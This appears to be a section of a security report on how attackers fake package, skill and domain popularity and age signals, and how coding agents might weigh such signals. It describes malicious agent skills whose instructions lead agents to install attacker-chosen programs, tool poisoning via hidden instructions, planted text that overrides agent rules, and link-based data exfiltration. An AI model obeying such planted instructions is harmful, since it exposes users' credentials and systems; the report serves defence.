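An attacker can't change a package's creation date on npm or a domain's registration date, but the dates in a project's code history are much less reliable. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) examines how much effort it takes to fake common measures of a free software project's popularity and upkeep. It notes that GitHub and similar sites show the dates of code changes exactly as the maintainer supplies them, so a maintainer can upload years of invented history in a day. A check on a project's age should therefore use the registry's date.

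### Domains registered early and left idle

The attackers behind the SolarWinds espionage campaign controlled infected machines through a domain registered in 2018. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Strategically Aged Domain Detection* (December 2021), the domain was quiet for two years, and its traffic rose about 165-fold after the attack began in March 2020. Two domains that served the Pegasus spyware were also about two years old when they became active, so all three domains would have passed an age check.

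To find similar cases, Palo Alto Networks searched for domains that had little traffic for months or years and then suddenly joined the most active 5%. In September 2021 it found about 26,000 a day. Only 3.8% were malicious, while 19% were "suspicious" and 2% were "not safe for work". These add up to 24.8%, although the study's summary gives 22.27%. The suspicious group includes parked and near-empty sites, as in Unit 42's study of new domains, so most of this total is weak evidence of danger.

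The 3.8% is three times the 1.27% that the company had found among new domains, but this doesn't mean that old domains are riskier than new ones. The study selected domains for a sudden jump in traffic, which most old domains never have. It also counted a domain as malicious if a single VirusTotal scanner flagged it, which may be a looser standard than the one behind the 1.27%. Blocking every domain with such a jump would stop about 25 other domains for each malicious one, and an agent usually can't measure a domain's traffic.

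Aged domains also get past tools that focus on new ones. Palo Alto Networks acknowledges that its detector for newly registered domains misses attacks that use old ones.

### Packages that turn malicious later

Waiting is even cheaper with packages, because npm charges nothing to publish a public one. *Beyond Typosquatting* had collected 240 npm packages with confusing names and confirmed malware, and *ConfuGuard* examined how long each had been public before the malware was added. Most contained malware on the first day, but 32 (13.3%) received it five or more days after release.

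The researchers used the last update before npm removed the package to estimate when the malware arrived. If an attacker updated a package that was already malicious, this method would overstate the delay. But the sample includes only detected attacks, so it leaves out packages whose owners were still waiting to attack.

A rule that packages must be at least five days old would have let those 32 through, but a five-day cooldown on new releases would still have applied to the release with the malware.

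Some attackers wait much longer. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a repository that looked like a machine-learning project for six months before its owner added a link to malware.

A minimum age for accounts is even weaker, because an attacker only has to wait once and can then publish any number of items from the same account. ClawHub, a marketplace for agent skills, accepted uploads from any account more than a week old. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that attackers published at least 1,184 malicious skills there in early 2026 from 12 accounts, one of which published 677 of them.

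### How attackers inflate download counts

Because automated systems download nearly every new npm release, publishing more releases raises a package's download count. Tenable's *Download pumping* (2026) measured this by publishing many releases of three test packages:

| Test package | Average downloads per release |
|---|---|
| Only the version number changed | 136 |
| Had an install script that stayed the same | 142 |
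| Had an install script that changed each time | 158 |

The differences are small, but they suggest that a package gets more downloads if it attracts security scanners. A few of the downloads that make a package look popular may therefore come from tools checking whether it is malware.

Attackers have made a package look established by publishing many versions of it. They published 428 harmless versions of ambar-src, an npm package of simple utilities, in two hours. When they added malware three days later, the package already had more than 30,000 downloads. It eventually had 724 versions and about 50,000 downloads, or about 70 per version. That rate is half what Tenable's plainest test package received from automated systems, so the total is not evidence that anybody used ambar-src. The many versions also made the package look actively maintained.

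An age check would have worked better, since the package was three days old when its malicious version was released. npm removed the package within five hours of that release, according to KBI.Media's *New Malicious npm Package Highlights the Speed at Which Supply Chain Risks*, so a one-day cooldown would have been enough.

Attackers can also inflate a package's download count by automating downloads. Tenable raised a test package's count to 17,000 in about an hour from an ordinary office laptop. In 2021 the developer Andy Richardson gave an unused package nearly a million downloads in a week. SpellBound, the name-checking tool described earlier, skips any package with at least 15,000 weekly downloads, so about an hour of automated downloads would exempt an imitation package from its check.

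### Why counts mislead even when nobody cheats

If each release gets 136 automated downloads, an honest maintainer who publishes every day would get about 4,000 downloads a month with no users. npm describes its statistics as "naïve by design".

Build servers can also inflate download counts because they may install the same packages for every test. A coding agent can have the same effect if it starts each task in a fresh environment. Ten developers whose agents each run 20 tasks a day could add 200 downloads a day to every package their project uses, and the count would then mostly reflect how often the agents start new tasks.

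Using PyPI's logs to filter out known mirrors doesn't solve this, because people and agents both normally use pip. In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) downloaded packages repeatedly with a script, and those downloads still fell into the category they treated as human.

### Who buys GitHub stars

Stars are harder to fake than downloads because each account can give a repository only one. But sellers who control many accounts offer stars for money. He and colleagues found prices from $0.10 to $1.62 a star in July 2024, often with delivery promised within hours or days.

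The researchers searched GitHub's public activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single repository and did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that starred many of the same repositories within short periods. They identified 6.0 million suspected fake stars, about 1.8% of all stars given in that time. They then narrowed the results to 18,617 repositories where fake stars made up most of a sudden spike in stars.

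Nobody can confirm from public data that a particular star is fake, but the repositories look suspicious. About 90% of them no longer existed by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. Many of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. He and colleagues infer that most were malware in disguise, though they could not inspect the deleted files.

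Fake-star campaigns peaked in July 2024, when about one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month had one. A sudden rise in stars is therefore weak evidence that a repository is trustworthy. Age would have been a better guide, because 84% of the repositories with these campaigns were active for less than ten days. Agents that install from registries would rarely encounter these repositories, since only 229 of the 18,617 had a linked package.

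### Do fake numbers attract real users?

Small amounts of faked popularity seem to have little effect on people. Shen and Sood took 622 new Python packages with public GitHub repositories and chose 100 at random to receive stars from people they knew. They also bought 50 stars for each of 25 packages in this group. Three months later, they found no effect on downloads. In a second experiment, they raised the median download count of a random set of packages from about 20 to 100, again without a detectable effect.

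The researchers caution that their experiments could not detect a single company adopting a package, and that faking on a larger scale might work. Hao He and colleagues did find a small effect. A 1% increase in a repository's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the effect of real stars. After two months, the association turned negative.

These results are little reassurance if an agent follows a fixed rule. If the agent accepts any package with 1,000 downloads, an attacker only needs to reach that number, without having to persuade the agent.

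Fake numbers also have more effect where they determine what people see first. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* (2026) describes a test skill that researchers published on ClawHub. The skill claimed to manage email and calendars but secretly reported the user's name and network domain. ClawHub limited repeat downloads, but a programming mistake let the researchers get around the limits and add more than 20,000 fake downloads. The skill rose to the top of its category, and users ran it about 3,900 times in six days. When the researchers asked an agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks, it picked theirs because that skill had the highest score, which depended partly on downloads.

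There was no comparison skill without faked downloads, and the 3,900 runs could have come from far fewer users. Still, the result is much stronger than any in Shen and Sood's experiments, probably because ClawHub ranked search results by downloads. ClawHub fixed the mistake within a day of Silverfort's report.

Jamieson O'Reilly had already tested the same marketplace in January 2026, when it was called ClawdHub. He published a skill with a backdoor in it. 404 Media reports that the skill was called "What Would Elon Do", and O'Reilly told The Stack that he had inflated its download count to more than 4,000.

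Criminals have used the same approach. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that automated accounts downloaded malicious skills in bulk and left good reviews, and one of the skills reached the top of its category. A campaign on another marketplace, skills.sh, recorded more than 1.7 million installations in July 2026. The paper lists inflated rankings among that campaign's methods, so some of those installations may also be fake.

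ClawHub has since added automatic scanning, but Palo Alto Networks found five malicious skills there between February and May 2026. One had a file that exceeded the scanners' size limits.

### Fake dependents and long records

An attacker can inflate a package's number of dependents by publishing the dependent packages too, although this looks harder than faking downloads. Swierzy and colleagues found 71,710 sham packages on npm, about 2% of all those publicly listed. They were apparently created to profit from tea, a scheme that rewards the maintainers of influential projects. The researchers checked 100 of the packages by hand and found that none had been misclassified.

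Of the 1,000 npm packages with the most direct dependents, 532 were shams. None of the top 1,000 by direct and indirect dependents combined were shams. Indirect dependents include packages that depend on a dependent, and the most popular real packages have so many that they outranked every sham. A sham could still pass a modest threshold on either count.

Who depends on a package matters more than how many do. Many of the sham packages had thousands of dependents but fewer than ten downloads a week, a mismatch that is easy to spot. Swierzy and colleagues suggest checking whether projects already known to be genuine depend on the package. To fake that, an attacker has to persuade or deceive the maintainers of a real project. The researchers also consider a measure's history harder to fake than its current value, because the attacker has to keep up the pretence for the whole period.

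### How the xz attacker earned trust

The xz backdoor shows that a determined attacker can build a genuine record. xz Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021, did useful work for more than two years and became a maintainer who could publish releases. In February 2024 they published a release with a hidden backdoor that could have given them control of many servers. An engineer discovered it about five weeks later while investigating slow logins.

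Nearly every signal in this report would have been reassuring. The project was about 15 years old, its enormous user base was real, and the maintainer's account had a public record of good work. Only the release was new, which protected many people because most stable versions of Linux had not yet adopted it.

He and colleagues cite xz as an example of complex social engineering. They found no evidence that attackers have used fake stars to support such an attack.

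### Taking over an existing reputation

An attacker can steal a maintainer's account, as in the axios and chalk attacks. This is much quicker than earning trust, and the compromised package's age, downloads and dependents are all real.

An attacker can also claim an abandoned name that other projects may still refer to. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* lists this as one way to take over a trusted skill. In a similar case in 2022, an attacker hijacked ctx, a PyPI package that had not changed since 2014, after registering the expired domain of its maintainer's email address. Any age check would still have shown the package as more than seven years old.

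An attacker can make a domain look old by buying it before its registration lapses completely, because it usually keeps its original creation date. If the registration does lapse, the next owner gets a new creation date and an age check still works. Unit 42's rule for new domains also covers recent changes of owner, so it could catch a domain bought before it lapsed.

An attacker can also host malicious content on a well-known service. Every malicious repository in the fake-star study was on github.com, so a check on the domain's age or popularity would have passed them all. It would also have passed the phishing pages on Blogspot described earlier.

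An attacker can also make a new file look established by getting it accepted into a trusted collection. In June 2026 researchers at Air Security submitted a skill to an open-source community repository, whose maintainers reviewed and accepted it. The researchers then advertised the skill on Instagram and gained control of more than 26,000 agents, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills*.

### When nothing is malicious at review time

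Air Security's skill passed every scanner because its files contained nothing harmful. The files directed the agent to a documentation page that the researchers controlled, and the researchers added harmful instructions to it after the review.

SafeDep's demonstration, described earlier, was similar, except that the malicious code would arrive later through a package that the skill's script depended on. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* calls this a deferred dependency.

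An age check has to run each time the script fetches the dependency, rather than once when the user installs the skill. If the package did not exist during the review, it will be new when the attacker publishes it. If a harmless version already existed, the package may look old and only the malicious release will be new, so the check has to cover the age of the release as well as the package.

Web pages are harder to check because no registry records when their content changed. A page on a ten-year-old domain can carry new instructions every hour. The paper cites a scan of 142,836 published skills in which 17,822 (12%) relied on untrusted outside sources for instructions.

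### Is it worth making attackers wait or pay?

Signals that attackers can fake may still be useful if faking them is hard. *ConfuGuard* makes this argument for its metadata checks, while acknowledging that attackers can get around them.

To show where the argument works, the table compares three attackers who would expect to make $50, $5,000 and $1 million from one attempt if nothing got in their way. It lists what each can still expect after meeting a requirement. Most of the inputs are invented: faking 1,000 downloads costs $1 of effort, two years of part-time maintenance costs $100,000, and each day of waiting with a harmless package carries a 0.1% risk that somebody discovers the plan. Stars cost 10 cents each, the lowest price that He and colleagues found. The row for a malicious release is based on the assumption that 1 in 41 survives three days, as in the 12 hijackings described earlier.

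| Requirement | Expects $50 | Expects $5,000 | Expects $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 downloads | $49 | $4,999 | $999,999 |
| Package at least 30 days old | $49 | $4,850 | $970,000 |
| 1,000 stars | Loss | $4,900 | $999,900 |
| Malicious release public for 3 days | $1 | $122 | $24,000 |
| Two years of trusted work | Loss | Loss | $900,000 |

Waiting 30 days with a harmless package reduces an attacker's expected gain by only about 3%, because there is nothing in the package to find. Leaving a malicious release in public for three days reduces it by about 98%. That second figure is probably too high for attackers who expect a cooldown, since they may hide their malware better, but a delay clearly reduces the gain more once the harmful code is public.

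A minimum age for packages also delays an attacker only once. Someone who prepares a new package every day can attack every day after the first month. Waiting does tie up some money for phishers. A phisher who uses 100 domains a day would need a stock of 3,000 to satisfy a 30-day rule. These would cost about $5,400 at $1.79 each, the average lowest price for the newest domain endings. The larger risk may be that a registrar notices the bulk purchase and suspends all the domains before they are old enough to use.

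Small payments probably deter only the least profitable attacks. The repositories in the fake-star study had about 205 fake stars each, which would cost about $20 at the lowest price. Criminals evidently considered that worthwhile even for repositories that lasted only days. The evidence from domain prices, discussed earlier, is mixed.

Waiting is harder for attackers whose opportunity is short. Someone who steals a maintainer's account may lose it within hours, and someone who imitates a project that is trending this week can't wait a month. Espionage groups have time to wait, as the SolarWinds domain shows.

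A download threshold also delays honest newcomers far more than it delays attackers. Reaching 1,000 real users took 50 weeks in the earlier example, while faking 1,000 downloads takes minutes. A minimum age requirement would make both groups wait equally long.

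## How should an agent act on these signals?

An agent that finds that a package, skill or web address is new or rare can accept it, refuse it, use an older release, run the code in an environment that has no credentials, wait a few days or ask a person. The best choice depends on how likely the item is to be harmful and how much damage it could do. Newness and rarity are useful signals for packages but much less useful for agent skills and tool servers, because nearly all skills and tool servers are recent and their usage counts are unreliable.

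### What changes when an agent chooses

An agent can install a package and run its code within seconds, many times a day. *Package security defenses for AI agents* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that a human developer might hesitate over an unfamiliar package, but an agent will install whatever it thinks solves the task. Agents also tolerate extra steps better than people do, however, so an agent can look up the creation date of every package it installs, including the indirect dependencies that a person would rarely check.

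An agent may also install something because it read instructions to do so. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 703 malicious agent skills from public sources. In 86.3% of them, the instructions named a trusted-looking program as a prerequisite, often a variant of "openclaw-agent", and led the agent to install it. In such cases the attacker chooses the program and also writes any claim in the instructions that it is popular, so the agent should get ages and counts from the registry. The rule that uses them is safer in the package manager's settings than in the agent's prompt, where planted text could override it. Some malicious skills edit an agent's configuration files, so *Towards Secure Agent Skills* suggests making them read-only during normal operation.

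Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choices, and Churilov found that even different models invent some of the same package names. This makes popularity among agents weaker evidence of safety than popularity among people. Suppose 500 people install a malicious package, and each independently has a 1% chance of noticing something wrong. The chance that at least one of them notices is over 99%. If 500 copies of one agent install it and they all notice or miss the same things, the chance is still 1%, even though the download count is the same.

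### What current products check

When Renovate builds a lock file, it gives npm a cut-off date, and npm then considers only releases published before that date, including those of indirect dependencies. An agent can use the same npm option. In an environment that people rarely update, a relative limit such as "seven days ago" works better than a fixed date, because with a fixed date the agent would get no newer releases until somebody changed the setting. According to Willison (2026), pip 26.0 accepted only a fixed date, and version 26.1 added relative limits.

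The code editor Cursor also lets team administrators hold back a version of an extension until it has been public for a set number of hours, according to a reply to jsimecek's request on Cursor's forum, *Adding VS Code extensions.autoUpdateDelay (minimumReleaseAge)*.

For web addresses, OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a check that resembles a prevalence check but has a narrower purpose. Opening a web address sends that address to the site's owner. Planted instructions can lead an agent to add private data to an address on the attacker's site, and the attacker can read the data in the site's logs. The user may never notice, because the agent could do this while loading an image.

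Before an agent opens an address automatically, OpenAI checks whether an independent web crawler has recorded that exact address. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it has recorded is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. If there is no match, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. The crawler doesn't use agents' requests to find addresses, so a planted address would not count as known just because thousands of agents requested it.

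This check can give the opposite result from a check on domain age. A new address on a ten-year-old domain fails it, while a phishing page passes if the crawler has already found it. OpenAI says a match does not show that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. An agent could reasonably use both checks, since they cover different risks.

OpenAI says it decided against relying on an allowlist (a list of approved sites) because a link to an approved site can redirect to an unapproved one, and a strict list causes so many warnings that people learn to click through them. An allowlist works better for packages, because an agent may need only a company's private registry and a few vetted public packages. Nesbitt recommends using one for packages.

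Other controls depend on the type of action. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's browser has a "Watch mode" that requires the user to confirm sensitive actions such as payments. A wrapper program intercepts an agent's install commands or changes to dependencies, and YUL, described earlier, works similarly.

| Control | What it checks | What happens if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| npm's cut-off date | When each release came out | npm uses an older release, or stops if there is none |
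| Cursor's extension delay | How long the version has been public | Cursor holds back the install or update |
| npm 12 | Whether the user has allowed a dependency's install script | npm skips the script |
| YUL | Whether the requested version allows the latest release | YUL blocks the change and names a version to use |
| OpenAI's link check | Whether a crawler has recorded the exact address | The agent tries another site, or the user sees a warning |
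| OpenAI's Watch mode | Whether the action is sensitive | The browser waits for the user to confirm |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Whether the action looks dangerous | The agent looks for another way, and stops after three blocks in a row |
| Allowlist | Whether the site or package is on the list | The agent can't use it |

Of these controls, only the npm date and Cursor's delay use age, and only OpenAI's link check uses anything like prevalence. None requires a minimum number of users. Nesbitt recommends rejecting packages below a popularity or age threshold, but the evidence for using age is much stronger than the evidence for using popularity.

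### Working through the calendar package

In the opening example, a coding agent is about to install a calendar package that first appeared yesterday and has 40 downloads. Suppose its name also resembles that of a popular package. The calculation below is only illustrative because it combines rough estimates, given in earlier sections, from different registries and years.

The PyPI scan by Montaruli and colleagues gives a base rate of 1 malicious upload in 1,000. Every upload is a new release, but most are updates to older packages, so the package's age adds information here and the release's age does not.

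| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of harm | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any upload | | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| The package is new | 11 | 11 to 999 | 1.1% |
| It has few downloads | 1.07 | 12 to 999 | 1.2% |
| Its name resembles a popular one | 5 | 59 to 999 | 5.6% |

The 5.6% estimate is probably too high because the signals overlap. As in the invented registry, the download count adds almost no information beyond the package's age. The ratio for similar names was measured on packages of all ages, and harmless new packages may more often have names like those of popular ones because the obvious names are taken. If the name check flags harmless new packages twice as often as harmless older ones, its ratio falls from 5 to 2.5. The probability is then 2.7%.

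The package has also survived a day on the registry, which is mildly reassuring. In Santos-Grueiro's wider set of hijacked npm packages, 24% of malicious versions had no advisory after one day, 17% had none after a week and 10% had none after a month. If malicious new packages survive at the same rates, the probability of harm falls as follows:

| Time on the registry | Original name | Name resembles a popular one |
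|---|---|---|
| Just published | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 1 day | 0.26% | 0.66% |
| 7 days | 0.19% | 0.47% |
| 30 days | 0.11% | 0.27% |

With the invented costs from the section on false alarms, blocking a package was worthwhile if its chance of being malicious was above 0.2% on a machine with credentials, or above 16.7% in a throwaway sandbox. The agent can therefore try either version of the package in the sandbox today. On the machine with credentials, it should wait about a week if the name is original and more than a month if the name resembles a popular one.

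These waiting times may be too short for a package with no users, because the survival rates come from established packages. Waiting also helps only if the agent then checks, before installing, whether the registry has removed the package or published a warning.

### Where the name came from

If the model produced the name of a day-old package from memory, it probably invented the name, and a different base rate applies. Churilov later found 25 invented names on the registries, and between 1 and 23 of them (4% to 92%) could be malicious. Even 4% is 20 times the threshold for a machine with credentials, so the agent should look for the package it actually needs.

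A package name that came from a web page or a skill also deserves more suspicion than one the user supplied. No study appears to have measured the base rate for packages that agents install because of such sources. An agent could still record where each name came from and tell the user, since this takes almost no effort.

### Choosing a response

The agent can combine these results with what it knows about the task:

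| What the agent finds | What it should usually do |
|---|---|
| An established package whose chosen release has passed the cooldown | Proceed |
| An established package whose latest release is hours old | Use an older release |
| A new package needed for a test or experiment | Run it in isolation |
| A new package with an original name, needed in the real application | Wait, then check again |
| A new package with an invented or confusing name, or an install script | Ask a person and suggest an alternative |

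An older release is often the easiest safe option, and the package manager can select it automatically. But the agent may need the new release if a published advisory confirms that it fixes a vulnerability, and the older release may itself be malicious. ReversingLabs quotes Varun Sharma, head of the security company StepSecurity, on a March attack on the security scanner Trivy. Renovate and Dependabot proposed updates that pinned projects to malicious versions of Trivy's GitHub Actions. Some maintainers accepted the updates, and their projects then leaked secrets on every run. The agent should check for advisories before choosing a version.

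A sandbox limits the harm a package can do only while the package stays inside it. Nesbitt suggests allowing network access while the package manager downloads packages, then cutting it off before any of their code runs. The sandbox should contain no credentials or keys. If the agent then adds the package to the real application, the code may run on a machine that has them. The agent can instead finish its work in the sandbox and add the package to the real application after its waiting period.

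Asking a person does not reliably stop dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous ones. A useful request would give the reason for concern and an alternative. For example, the agent could explain that the package is one day old, that the model may have invented its name, and that an eight-year-old package does the same job. If nobody is available, the agent can prepare the change for review and continue with other work. Nesbitt recommends such a review for any new dependency, with the agent showing how the lock file would change before it installs anything.

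### How many agent skills are malicious?

Agent skills are harder to judge than packages. The share of skills that researchers call malicious ranges from about 0.1% to nearly half, mostly because the researchers count different things.

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. A scan flagged 4,287 for suspicious patterns, and the researchers ran these in isolated containers with fake credentials. They reviewed the skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills examined. The true figure is probably higher, because 1.9% of a sample of the unconfirmed candidates turned out to be missed attacks, which suggests about 78 more across all the unconfirmed candidates. Most of the others in the sample contained triggers that had not fired during the 60-second test.

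The figure also depends on how reviewers define malice. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) reviewed the same 157 skills and found clear malicious intent in only 95. They judged the rest harmless, risky but well-meant, or too ambiguous to classify, although the registries had removed all 157.

Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned 134,934 skills and confirmed 131 as malicious: 48 of 30,228 on ClawHub (0.16%), 83 of 102,194 on LobeHub (0.08%) and none of 2,512 on skills.sh. The true number is probably higher, because their detector used a strict setting that caught about half of the malicious skills in a laboratory test, and reviewers disagreed about another 121 skills.

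An earlier sample from ClawHub had a much higher rate of malicious skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 skills confirmed as malicious by hand, and *MalSkillBench* gives the sample size as 3,984. One campaign can change the rate greatly, because attackers often upload many skills at once. A single actor accounted for 54% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found, and two accounts had published 81% of the 703 in *MalSkillBench*.

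Automated labels give far higher figures. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used language models to assess 6,309 moderately popular skills and flagged about 5% as suspicious or malicious. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) found that ClawHub's signals labelled more than 30% of its skills as suspicious or malicious. Yang and colleagues found that for 45.8% of skills, the recommendation from NVIDIA's skillspector, one of ClawHub's scanners, was not to install.

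| Source | Skills examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, rechecking Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Clear malicious intent | 0.10% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | Malicious after human review | 0.10% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious when run, then reviewed | 0.16% |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 3,984 | Malicious after human review | 1.9% |
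| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 | Flagged by a language model | 5% |
| Hu and colleagues | 26,502 | Labelled suspicious or malicious by ClawHub | Over 30% |
| Yang and colleagues | 84,560 | skillspector advised against installing | 45.8% |

An agent should start from the confirmed figures and treat the automated labels as weak signals. A scanner that flags 45.8% of skills, nearly all of them harmless, has a likelihood ratio of at most about 2.2 even if it catches every malicious one.

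### Do age and downloads separate good skills from bad ones?

No published study appears to have compared the ages or install counts of malicious and harmless skills, but both signals are probably weak. Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025, so in June 2026 a rule against skills less than a year old would have flagged every skill. A 30-day rule would flag fewer, but most skills older than that have had little scrutiny.

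*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) covers 65,175 skills that were on ClawHub in June 2026. Of these, 63% dated from March or April, and 78% had no stars or comments. With so little feedback, there is little sign that anyone has examined most of them.

Download counts change too quickly for an agent to rely on a fixed threshold. Hu and colleagues found that most ClawHub skills had between 30 and 60 downloads in March 2026. By June the median was 515, according to Xiong and Zhang. A rule that required 100 downloads would have blocked most skills in March and probably far fewer three months later. Automated downloads may account for much of the increase, so the skills had not necessarily become safer or gained real users.

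Xiong and Zhang also tested seven simple features, including downloads, stars and versions, and found that none consistently predicted which skills would stay listed. In the March data, skills that stayed listed tended to have fewer downloads than those that disappeared, but in the June data they tended to have more. Harmless skills can disappear too, so this is only indirect evidence about malice, but it shows that a rule based on one month's data could easily fail in another.

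Reading the skill works better, though it still causes many false alarms. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the best detector, skill-vetter, caught 93% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of about 15. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, about 2% of its alerts would be correct. The tests left out risky and ambiguous skills, which would probably cause more false alarms in practice.

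### What an agent should do with a skill

Many harmless skills need powerful tools, so blocking those tools would make the skills useless. Pandey and colleagues found signs that half of the skills could run shell commands and 13% could access credentials. A skill's author can list the tools it uses, but only 770 of 6,061 readable skills listed any, and 59% of those lists left something out. In at least one major agent, listing a tool removes the confirmation prompt for it and leaves all other tools available, so a list that looks restrictive can give the skill more freedom.

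The safest general approach is to run new skills without credentials and ask for approval again when their contents change. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* proposes linking the user's approval to a hash of the skill's files, so that the approval no longer applies if the files change. To avoid constant requests, the agent could ask again only after a substantial change. The hash would not cover web pages or packages that the skill fetches later, so those need separate checks.

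Waiting is less useful for skills than for packages. When a registry deletes a malicious package, later installs normally fail. A skill is a folder of files that people copy, and removing it from a marketplace does not affect the copies. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes a campaign in July 2026 in which platforms removed the malicious skill within 12 hours of receiving a report, but copies remained in other repositories, on sites that had duplicated the listing and on users' machines. An agent should therefore compare a skill's contents with those of known malicious skills, wherever it found the skill.

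### Tool servers and APIs

A tool server gives an agent extra functions, such as searching a database or sending email. Many servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. The main danger researchers look for is tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model.

There is no reliable base rate for malicious tool servers. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) extracted about 31,000 tools from four registries and found suspicious descriptions on 18 servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 servers on the public internet and reported tool-poisoning problems on 47, or 11%. Neither result shows how many server owners meant to cause harm.

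Rarity is a poor risk signal for tool servers, since a server may have few users simply because it is broken. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) tested 400 servers drawn at random from a census of 24,135. Only 48.8% completed the opening exchange with a client, and 37.5% never started.

A tool server's short life is also weak evidence that it is malicious. In *Exposed by Design*, 193 of 464 confirmed servers (41.6%) were missing from the next scan three days later. If harmless servers disappear as quickly as harmful ones, age is a poor way to tell them apart.

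An old server can also run new code. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examines how servers change between versions under the same name, including cases where a server gains users' trust and then changes its behaviour. If the server is a package, the agent can pin its version and apply a cooldown to updates. If the owner runs it remotely, the agent can save the approved tool descriptions and ask the user again when they change. This would detect new instructions in a description, but not a change in what the server does with the data it receives.

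A web API has the same weakness, because its owner can change it at any time without publishing a release. Its domain has a registration date, but there is usually no public count of its users. An agent can reduce the risk by taking the address from the provider's documentation instead of the model's memory, and by sending only the data the task needs.

### Can agents already make these decisions?

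No benchmark yet measures how well agents respond to new or rare packages. Singla and colleagues have proposed DepDec-Bench, which would test whether agents choose dependencies sensibly as well as whether their code works. Each task would use a fixed copy of a real project. The agent could solve some tasks with a package the project already has, while others would justify adding a new one. Half of the benchmark would specify which packages and versions are allowed, and the other half would leave that choice to the agent. Singla and colleagues have not published scores for any model.

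A preliminary study found that agents chose versions with known vulnerabilities in 2.46% of the dependencies they added or updated, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed version was already available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. The agents and people may have worked on different kinds of tasks, so the difference doesn't prove that agents choose less carefully.

The planned scores cover known vulnerabilities and compliance with a project's rules, but not newness or rarity. During an attack, they could reward an agent for installing a malicious release, because one published an hour ago has no known vulnerabilities. A task could include a cooldown in the project's rules, then offer the agent a new release and a slightly older safe one. The closest existing test is the planted-repository experiment by Spira and colleagues, described earlier.
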